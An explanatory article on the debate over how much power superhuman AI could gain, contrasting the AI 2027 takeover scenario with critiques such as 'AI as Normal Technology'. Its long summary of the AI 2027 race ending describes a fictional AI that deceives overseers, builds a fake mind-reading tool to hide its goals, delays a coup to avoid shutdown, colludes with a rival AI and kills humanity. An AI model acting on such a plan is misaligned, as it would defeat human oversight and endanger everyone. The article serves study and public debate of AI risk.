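# How much real-world power superhuman AI would have: the dispute between takeover scenarios and their critics

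## From intelligence to control: the question and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world that humans cannot reverse. Much of the writing about it concerns whether anyone will build an AI capable enough, or whether such an AI would have harmful goals. The dispute described here is over how much an AI could get done if it thought far better than people do and aimed at control.

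In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines such a system as millions of copies of one model running in a data center. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system has no body, but it can do anything a person can do from a computer. Amodei thinks this "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try.

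The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more skeptical. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Lee grants that an AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions. But people would still have to climb the telephone poles and work the mine in Chile, and Lee doubts that they would put up with taking orders through an earpiece. On this view, the AI would be a very influential adviser.

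Both men accept limits on what intelligence can do. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even a country of geniuses would be slowed by the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find some way to do without human workers, though perhaps only after decades. They disagree about how long these limits would hold against a very intelligent AI trying to get around them.

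Writing on this question falls into two groups. Fast-takeover scenarios are stories in which AI takes over within months or a few years of becoming superhuman. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its summary concludes that superintelligent AIs "will dictate humanity's future". Counter-scenarios are replies arguing that the same advances would not bring takeover, or not soon. The most prominent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. They present their case as an argument rather than a story, and in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they consider year-by-year scenarios a meaningful exercise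 only for people who already hold the opposing worldview.

### Terms

Capability is how well a system performs thinking tasks such as planning, predicting, designing and arguing. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, including against opposition. Katja Grace illustrates the difference in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice, a genius in the stone age, may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from a society that cooperates with him. Grace says it is unclear how far this applies to AI, but guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge. Such a system would still lack Bob's legal rights and bank account.

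A superhuman system is an AI better than the best human experts at nearly all thinking tasks; many writers call this "superintelligence". The definition does not specify how much power the system has or how it became so capable. Whether AI will improve itself quickly is a large and separate debate, and the question of power takes the speed of self-improvement as given. Narayanan and Kapoor would be reluctant to assume such a system, because they find superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. But much of their case would still apply if they did assume it, because many of the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI system and a better design would not remove them.

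The key word in the definition of takeover is "reverse". A hacker who blacks out a city for a week does great damage but has not taken it over, because engineers restore the power and the police search for the hacker. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone.

A ceiling is a level of performance that more intelligence cannot raise, because the task itself sets the limit. Grace's plainest example is tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence can do no better than a bright child. Her other example is the weather, which has a ceiling because it is complicated. Amodei explains in a footnote that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the useful forecast by only about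 twenty days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, thinks intelligence in general is like this. He says adding more of it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because at some point the ball is already pretty round.

Even if Chollet is right, a ceiling on performance protects people less in a contest than in a solo task. A sprinter who is one percent faster than the field wins most races. Grace notes that the value of a performance in a competitive task depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so an AI could win even where there is little more to gain in absolute terms. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern similarly objects that arguments from diminishing returns overlook both how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth and the additional resources an AI could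 bring to a problem.

A bottleneck is a slow or scarce input that limits how fast work can go, however good the planning is. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) imagines research that consists of summarizing papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summarizing, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. Even if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, the whole job runs only 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast when the rest goes at the old speed. Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast.

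Bypassing a limit means reaching the same end without the limited input, as when a driver takes the ferry because the bridge is closed. The formula for bottlenecks assumes that the remaining work has to happen in the old way, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether it does.

### Influence, control and survival

People who argue about takeover often treat three different outcomes as one. An AI might gain influence, so that officials and companies follow its advice. It might gain irreversible control, so that nobody could remove it. Or it might become able to survive without humans, with machines running its power stations and chip factories.

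Influence, control and the ability to survive alone are different things, and the differences matter in practice. A president's favorite adviser may have enormous influence and still be fired. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes subtle manipulation. A dictator has control but relies on other people to grow food and repair power lines, and this dependence has not generally been enough to bring dictators down.

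Cotra, Lee's opponent in the debate, distinguishes taking control from surviving without humans in a January 2026 post on what she calls self-sufficient AI. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. The electricians in Lee's picture are therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could do without humanity soon. But unless they know there is something to refuse, and can refuse collectively for long enough, they are not a reason to doubt that an AI could rule.

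### Five steps from thinking to control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual worry in two steps: capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because a system that starts with only intelligence has to predict how people and institutions will react, persuade some of them, obtain resources such as money and computers, build things in the physical world, and defeat whoever resists. Karnofsky reports a similar list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose imagined AI hacks, manipulates people, makes money, plans better than its opponents and develops weapons.

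Critics expect limits at the first two steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of human forecasters using simple software at predicting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is chance. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which is harder than other persuasion. It is easier to talk a shopkeeper into recommending a film than into giving up the shop. But an AI may not often need to persuade people to act against their interests. In *AI 2027*, the officials who deploy the AI mostly wanted to deploy it anyway. A limit on this kind of persuasion also would not help much if people misjudge what their interests are.

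Society may also limit an AI's access to resources. Grace points out that what people can do depends on whether others pay them, listen to them, or recognize them as citizens, and society may grant an AI few of these privileges. The AI's earnings would go to its owners. She adds that intelligence makes surprisingly little difference among humans: by the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Humans may be too alike for this to show much, but Grace anticipates that objection and points to chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is very wide. Chess does show that people differ a lot in skill at a given task, but income surveys still include no one who is far better than every human at everything. Karnofsky thinks AIs could get around the social limit anyway, by making money through trading and recruiting people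 who would rent servers and property in their own names.

The main bottlenecks are in building things. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, Grace writes, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on board. Karnofsky replies that one genius is the wrong comparison. Assuming the first human-level system arrives around 2036, he estimates that the computing power used to train it could also run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is a good answer to concerns about the amount of thinking required, but a weaker one to concerns about waiting, since several hundred million engineers would still have to wait for concrete to set. The need for tacit knowledge also slows building. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

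The last step differs from the others because opponents are actively resisting. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that defenders will have AI too, and Grace argues that the right opponent to consider is a human with the latest AI tools. The leading AI developer may also have strong rivals from the start. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two companies trail the leader by only a month. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power fails if the AIs prefer to coordinate with one another against humans. Each position can be right about the case it describes, so much depends on whether the defenders' AI would actually help them.

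Multiplying the chances of success at each of the five steps understates the chance of a takeover. With a hypothetical 70 percent chance at each step, and a need to succeed at all five, a system would have about a 17 percent chance overall. But the same skill helps at every step, so the chances are not independent, and success at one step can make another unnecessary. A system with enough money has less need to persuade, and one that has persuaded the people who run an army may not have to build its own. The critics, in turn, need only one limit that the system cannot get around, provided every route to control runs into it.

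### Getting around a limit

The most direct way to bypass a limit is to replace the scarce input. Robots could replace electricians, and Amodei expects new methods that let biologists learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. But the first large robot fleets would be built in factories run by human workers, so for a while replacing human labor would still depend on it.

Getting other people to supply the input is quicker. An AI with money could hire electricians as any company does, and it could also deceive them. Karnofsky describes AIs that appear to work hard for the company that owns their servers while using those servers for their own projects, and Cotra mentions both manipulation and coercion as ways to obtain infrastructure. These methods need no new technology, but suppliers can stop supplying once they understand what they are part of, and a scheme that involves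 thousands of them gives many people the chance to find out.

Sometimes an AI could avoid the need for an input by taking a different route. Cotra thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it is decades away. Ceilings can also be avoided, by more ordinary means. For example, a system that cannot predict who will win an election can prepare for either result or make itself useful to both candidates.

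The AI's remaining option is to wait until the limit disappears. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, the AIs mostly behave well while companies and governments, for their own reasons, give them control of more decisions, vehicles and weapons. Amodei argues more generally that constraints that are hard in the short run often soften over time, except for physical laws. But waiting is risky for the AI, because every month gives people another chance to discover its goals and gives other developers more time to build something that could stop it.

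## The AI 2027 race ending: influence first, then factories, then force

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do a growing share of its research. By September 2027 in the story, its newest system, Agent-4, is a better AI researcher than any human and is secretly working against the company. Some safety staff suspect this, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The government demands a say in running the company, and in October a joint committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

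AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and AI has wiped out humanity by mid-2030. The AI spends a few months gaining influence and about two years building an industry, and only then uses force.

### Winning trust

After the vote, Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027, OpenBrain starts using 400,000 copies of Agent-5 internally, all sharing a memory. They are better at thinking than anyone alive, but they control very little because they still need permission to act. They run on the company's computers, older AIs monitor them, and the committee can shut them down.

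Agent-5 gets permission through office politics. It has read the company's email and Slack messages, so it can tell which evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. A ceiling on prediction hardly matters here, because Agent-5 only has to predict the reactions of ten people, some of whose messages it has read, rather than an election a year ahead. AI 2027 also makes the committee easy to persuade, since it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. Its appendix on persuasion adds that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

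By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It slants its advice to serve its own goals and quietly brokers favors between politicians. Some people refuse to use it, and rivals who do use it outperform them. Any official could still dismiss Agent-5, but would then be at a disadvantage against those who kept using it.

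### Why Agent-5 does not stage a coup

AI 2027 says that at the end of 2027 Agent-5 "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now". Agent-5 decides against one because people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. A footnote adds that humans are still ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so a risky move might let them stop Agent-5 for good. By comparison, Agent-5 loses almost nothing by waiting. It wants resources far beyond the solar system, and a delay of a few years would put only a tiny fraction of them out of reach.

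Suppose a takeover has probability *p* of succeeding now and *q* after waiting, and that waiting loses a fraction *c* of the prize. Waiting is better whenever *q*(1 − *c*) > *p*. If *c* is one in a million, it is worth waiting years to raise the odds from 90 to 91 percent. But *q* has to include the risk that people discover the plan in the meantime. Agent-5 can be patient largely because it designed much of the system that should be monitoring it.

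Scott Alexander, one of the authors, gives a different reason for building industry first in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI with bad goals would want an industrial base of its own so that it could kill all humans "without the lights going out". The worry about the plug concerns winning, and Alexander's, like Cotra's point about self-sufficient AI, concerns surviving afterwards. (Other writers dispute whether an AI would have to wait so long for either reason.)

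In the story, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, although Agent-5 has no factories or robot army at that point. The takeover therefore happens around the turn of the year. For a while, humans could still reverse it by switching off the computers, but nobody with the authority to do so wants to. Agent-5's control is much less secure at this stage than it is once it has robots, and a scandal or a change of mind among those in charge might have ended it.

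### Factories built by the people they replace

By mid-2028 the copies of Agent-5 think at about 200 times human speed, so half a calendar year is a century for them. The rest of the world cannot keep up. The American drug regulator processes new medicines at what AI 2027 calls "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". For a short time some people are still better than Agent-5 at niche skills, because it has only months of practical experience in most professions. To build factories it also needs workers, machines, materials and permits, and any of these could be a bottleneck.

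Agent-5 gets most of its factories through an arms race. It convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and it promises weapons that can resist them. The Chinese AIs make the same case about America to Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production without the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Agent-5 directs the workers who build the factories in every detail, through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Lee doubted that people would put up with such orders, but the workers in the story have lost their old jobs to AI, and the zones pay them extremely well.

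Agent-5 makes up for its lack of labor by hiring people, who then build the robots that replace them. Car plants and other existing factories switch to making robots, the robots help build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into making still more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, but they still depend on the human economy. AI 2027 estimates that a fully separate robot economy would double in about a year, and the zones grow faster than that because they can trade with the human economy around them.

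Converting industry is the most physically demanding step in the scenario. AI 2027 assumes it could happen about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. Alexander points to Willow Run, the plant where Ford was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for one. Ford had money, government support and existing factories, and Alexander expects a superintelligence to get all of these. But he is skeptical that it could do in one year what took Ford three.

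If the skepticism is right, the takeover would be slower but would still go ahead. Agent-5 prioritizes reliability over speed, so it could wait longer, though a buildup that took ten years instead of two would leave much more time for something to go wrong.

### The treaty and the attack

Armed opposition is the remaining limit on the AIs' power. By 2029 America and China both have huge arsenals of new weapons, and a war would endanger both countries' AIs. But the two systems have been cooperating since early 2028, when DeepCent-2, the Chinese one, recognized that Agent-5 was doing what it would have done. Their goals differ somewhat, but each would rather bargain with the other than leave humans in charge.

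The American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would want both nations to flourish. An appendix explains why such a swap would not require trust. If America cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as all of China's. The further the swap has gone, the more of its own infrastructure a cheater has to fight. Unfortunately, the same mechanism can enforce a bargain between the AIs, which is what this treaty really is. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs it replaces, and once it is running everywhere, there is no rival AI left that might have a reason to warn people.

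By the end of 2029 everyone knows that the machines could overpower them, but trust grows with each week that passes without treachery. That trust should not grow much, because an AI waiting for better odds would behave just as well. In early 2030 the robots run out of room, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then in mid-2030 releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

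In AI 2027, the attack uses very little of the industry that Agent-5 and its successor spent two years building. That industry makes victory close to certain and keeps the AI running once the people are gone.

### What the plot depends on

The plot depends on leaders who already want to believe the AI. In the other ending of AI 2027, two members of the same committee vote differently, and it decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies can't agree on a story, so their lies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Human control at this point therefore depends on a close vote on ambiguous evidence, and Agent-4 could lose that vote however well it plans. Refusing the AI a year later would be much harder, because by then officials rely on it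 for advice about everything, including whether to trust it. According to the summary of AI 2027, however, the slowdown ending leaves a group of senior company and government officials with power over the fate of humanity, because the superintelligence that OpenBrain eventually builds obeys them.

The arms race sways the committee, gets the AI into the military and clears away regulations. Alexander argues that governments would go along because of the difference in growth rates. If full automation means growth of 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation means 25 percent, the faster country's economy doubles relative to the slower one's in about four years. Without a rival, a government could take the time for inspections and keep people in charge of weapons, which would delay the factories and drones but might not prevent them. Alexander thinks that anyone offered a stake in a superintelligence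 would take it, and that an AI better than people at every trainable skill would also be better at politics.

The same team, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario without the race. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, America and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the special economic zones still exist in this scenario, but all the parties monitor them. The team recommends the deal, but according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo that July, it gives the deal or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The team evidently thinks that removing the race would change the outcome a great deal, and that governments probably won't remove it.

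Collusion between the AIs is harder to judge, because nobody has seen two superhuman systems bargain. DeepCent-2 is the only character that understands what Agent-5 is doing. If it told Beijing, or if the two AIs could not agree on what each would get, Agent-5 would lose the years it spends building undisturbed and might face a war before it was ready. But a warning would help only if people believed it, and this one would come from an AI that had bad goals of its own and was accusing an enemy's AI. The bargain also needs a technical advance. AI 2027 says that designing an AI that reliably carries out a treaty is impossible today but would become easy once someone had worked out how to give superintelligences the intended goals. In the story, the AIs work this out before people do.

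Finally, people have no independent AI as strong as Agent-5. OpenBrain monitors it with older models that are too weak to follow what it does, or with Agent-4, which is on its side. Alexander expects freely available models to be no help either, because they trail the leading companies by a year or two, about as long as the story takes to get from roughly today's systems to superintelligence. A trustworthy AI of equal strength could examine the fake mind-reading tool and the design of Consensus-1, and give officials a second opinion. Vitalik Buterin's reply to the scenario starts from the lack of such an AI.

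*AI 2040*, by the same authors, revises this point. It does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, but it still expects humans to lose control if the race continues. Both can be true only if the runners-up's AIs are also untrustworthy, or if nobody uses them for defense in time. A small lead weakens the assumption that Agent-5 has no equal, so the scenario depends more on the assumption that its equals would side with it.

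### What the authors doubt and what they have revised

AI 2027 does not claim to know how a superhuman system would take over, and compares the task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It describes a concrete path anyway, because an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win would have taught readers little. The authors explored many other branches and say they are not particularly attached to this one. In footnotes, they call it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 in the first place, and quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent.

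The chess comparison supports predictions about who wins better than predictions about any particular sequence of moves. Even predicting the winner relies on both players starting with similar pieces, which is not true of Agent-5 in December 2027.

Most of the later revisions concern when such a system might arrive. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their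 estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a researcher is, roughly, a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

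Their main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

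This is strong evidence that the opening of the story was plausible, but it has little bearing on how quickly the factories could be built. A superhuman AI researcher that arrived five months early would still need factories to build robots, and the estimate of how long those would take to build still relies on the same wartime comparison.

There is also a dispute about how much the evidence on AI capabilities shows. Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often agree that AI research will be automated early, but they expect the delay to come afterwards, when an AI has to become expert in fields where someone must first collect data from the outside world.

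## AI as Normal Technology: the case that intelligence is not power

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 takes about two months to go from outthinking every human to being practically impossible to remove. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence turns into power this way. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology," came out two weeks after *AI 2027* by coincidence, so it is a response to the general idea of superintelligence rather than to that scenario. The two teams have been debating each other since.

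### Human power comes from tools

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a chart that people who worry about superintelligence often use, which ranks species by intelligence and places future AI far above humans. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that power is the right thing to measure. Their own chart shows humanity's power growing through technology. The reasoning is close to Grace's about Alice and Bob. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge, tools and organizations let them change the planet's climate. In a sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

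Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. A better AI makes those people more capable too, so it doesn't have to pull ahead of them. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks are like this, and they don't count forecasting or persuasion among them. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

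Olivia Scharfman, who blogs about AI, calls this "approximately true by construction" in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). If AI is compared with a human who uses AI, every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human. Scharfman also doubts that speed explains the exceptions. Predicting protein shapes involves no time pressure, yet people had not got past about 40 percent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

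The comparison is partly right, because someone who can copy whatever the AI would do can never do worse than the AI alone. But this holds only while the AI is working for that person. The committee at OpenBrain acted with the help of a very strong AI, and that help ruined them. Anthony Aguirre expects this kind of reversal in general. According to the subtitle of an essay announced on the website Keep the Future Human, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

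Scott Alexander raised a different objection in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He wrote that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to push human abilities to the highest level possible, so an AI should be able to go well beyond them. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that he had missed the point because they had never said human ability was fixed. They argued that it grows with tools and training, and that advances in AI will raise it further. This is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it again assumes that the AI is on the human side.

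### Breaking the chain at the first arrow

Narayanan and Kapoor diagram their two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, once for each worldview, because the two camps want to intervene at different steps. People who expect superintelligence think that a sufficiently capable system will get power whatever anyone does. They therefore hope to prevent the second step through alignment, which means training an AI so that it would not act against human interests even if it could. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by keeping AI from getting that much power. They do not rely on AI staying weak, since they accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely.

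The step from capability to power is a sensible place to intervene because an AI's power depends on other people in a way that its capability does not. A change in design may make a model a better planner, but the model gets a bank account, a password or a robot only if someone supplies one or fails to guard it. Engineers already know many ways to limit such access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program or an employee can reach only the systems that the task requires. Auditors can examine an AI before anyone uses it, monitors can watch it at work, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a threshold. Designers can make important actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AIs can oversee more capable ones.

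Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to have to approve every action an AI takes. They think the reviewer would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, much as factory workers today monitor assembly lines.

They also expect an AI to earn its access gradually. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a company. This is a convincing answer to the old worry about an AI that takes its orders too literally, but it is less convincing about an AI like Agent-4, which understands what its owners want and behaves until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading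 models already deceive people to some extent, but they consider deception "a mere engineering problem". They say defenders can look inside the system and use AI to help detect lies, though how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in the tools for looking inside. In *AI 2027*, however, the tool is built by Agent-5, which is itself an AI.

Alexander accepts these controls for AI close to human level, where they would allow time to find something better, but he expects them to fail against a superintelligence. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will stop every attacker except the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Ordinary security depends on the assumptions that defenders know who their friends are, that attackers will put only limited effort into any one target, and that the law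 will still be there afterwards. A hostile superintelligence might break all three. Spy agencies do face opponents of this kind, and they work hard to make sure that their own employees are not enemy agents, which Alexander compares to alignment.

The analogy helps Narayanan and Kapoor too. Spy agencies apply the principle of least privilege by keeping most of their secrets from most of their staff. The traitors they failed to catch did a lot of damage without ending up in charge. But none of those traitors was smarter than the rest of the agency combined, or wrote its security procedures.

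### What slow adoption would slow down

The essay's best-known argument is that new technology spreads slowly. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this argument is mainly about the economy. Their safety argument depends on keeping AI under control, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and a reader can accept either argument without the other. Slow adoption still matters for takeover because they think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. If deployment takes decades, people will have that long to notice that something is wrong.

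"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its model for AI. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they organized work and whom they hired.

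Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is justified. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who does not yet know that the patient is ill. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The cars had to learn on real roads, and developers could expand the trials only as fast as safety allowed, whereas the program AlphaZero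 learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

These delays have several causes, and an AI that wanted control would not face all of them. Licenses and safety reviews bind a company that needs customers and can be sued, but not a system that works in secret and never applies for a license. The police may stop such a system if they notice it stealing money or renting servers under a false name.

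An AI would also have less trouble reorganizing old institutions. Edison's customers had buildings, managers and habits left over from steam power, but an organization made up of copies of one AI would have no staff to retrain. It would still have to deal with banks and suppliers that work at the usual pace.

Learning from the real world is the hardest of these delays to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organizations know is not written down, and that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people. Secrecy makes learning harder, because a conspirator that makes one visible mistake may not get another chance, while a self-driving car company can investigate an accident and try again. Alexander thinks the slowness comes mostly from today's AI needing far more examples than a person does. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or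 twenty hours at the wheel, and he sees no reason why an AI could not learn even faster. That seems right about driving, although a teenager also has sixteen years of experience moving around in the world. But learning from fewer examples would not shorten an experiment that takes six months to run.

An AI acting in secret could therefore escape most of the rules, but it would have to stay small. At that scale it could steal, hack and quietly influence people. It would need a government's open help to build anything like the special economic zones in *AI 2027*.

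### When people hand over power

Officials want to give Agent-5 that help, which makes this case harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Alexander says the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Alexander, a doctor, finds the number believable.

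Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Their original essay reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

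These figures are two years old, and they measure how AI spreads through a population, whereas a takeover would depend on a much smaller group. Alexander says the adopters that matter most in his team's scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies can use a new model as soon as they have it. He also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of influence over a government, because a single session with a chatbot could set a country's tariffs. Several media outlets suspected that this had happened in April 2025, but the Trump administration denies it. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in one month.

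Narayanan and Kapoor leave the military out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and deserves separate treatment. This is a large gap in an argument about takeover, since Agent-5 gets its factories by promising weapons to generals. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that cuts corners on a power station mostly harms itself. By that reasoning, countries would probably adopt AI carefully in hospitals but might not do so in weapons, which their analysis leaves out.

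"AI as Normal Technology" relies heavily on the market to keep civilian AI under control. It predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, and cites self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was careful and now leads, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license. Scharfman answers that companies racing to build the strongest AI have a reason to tolerate errors if doing so makes them faster. Scharfman also argues that a dangerous AI need not be error-prone, since a scheming AI that did excellent work would sell very well.

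Scharfman adds that AI already has access to important decisions. The American military uses it widely, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its best model for "all lawful purposes". This shows that institutions can move quickly when they want something badly enough, but not that the AI is making the decisions. Still, AI may gradually move from advising to deciding without anyone choosing to let it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan himself as expecting AI to take over most of Tim Cook's decision-making. If that happened, people at Apple could still overrule the AI, but officials in *AI 2027* have the same power and do not use it.

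Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people could give AI too much power. In their guide they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they say that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Their argument shows that people can withhold power from a very capable system. Whether people will do so depends on politics, and the history of electric factories offers little evidence about that.

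### Whether smarter means more powerful

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) distinguishes intelligence from power without relying on slow adoption. He points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are physicists, and they do not run the world. Donald Trump's power comes from the authority of the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Training an AI to write better code does not obviously give it any authority. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go have misled people about the link between intelligence and power, because they reward clever strategy much more than real life does.

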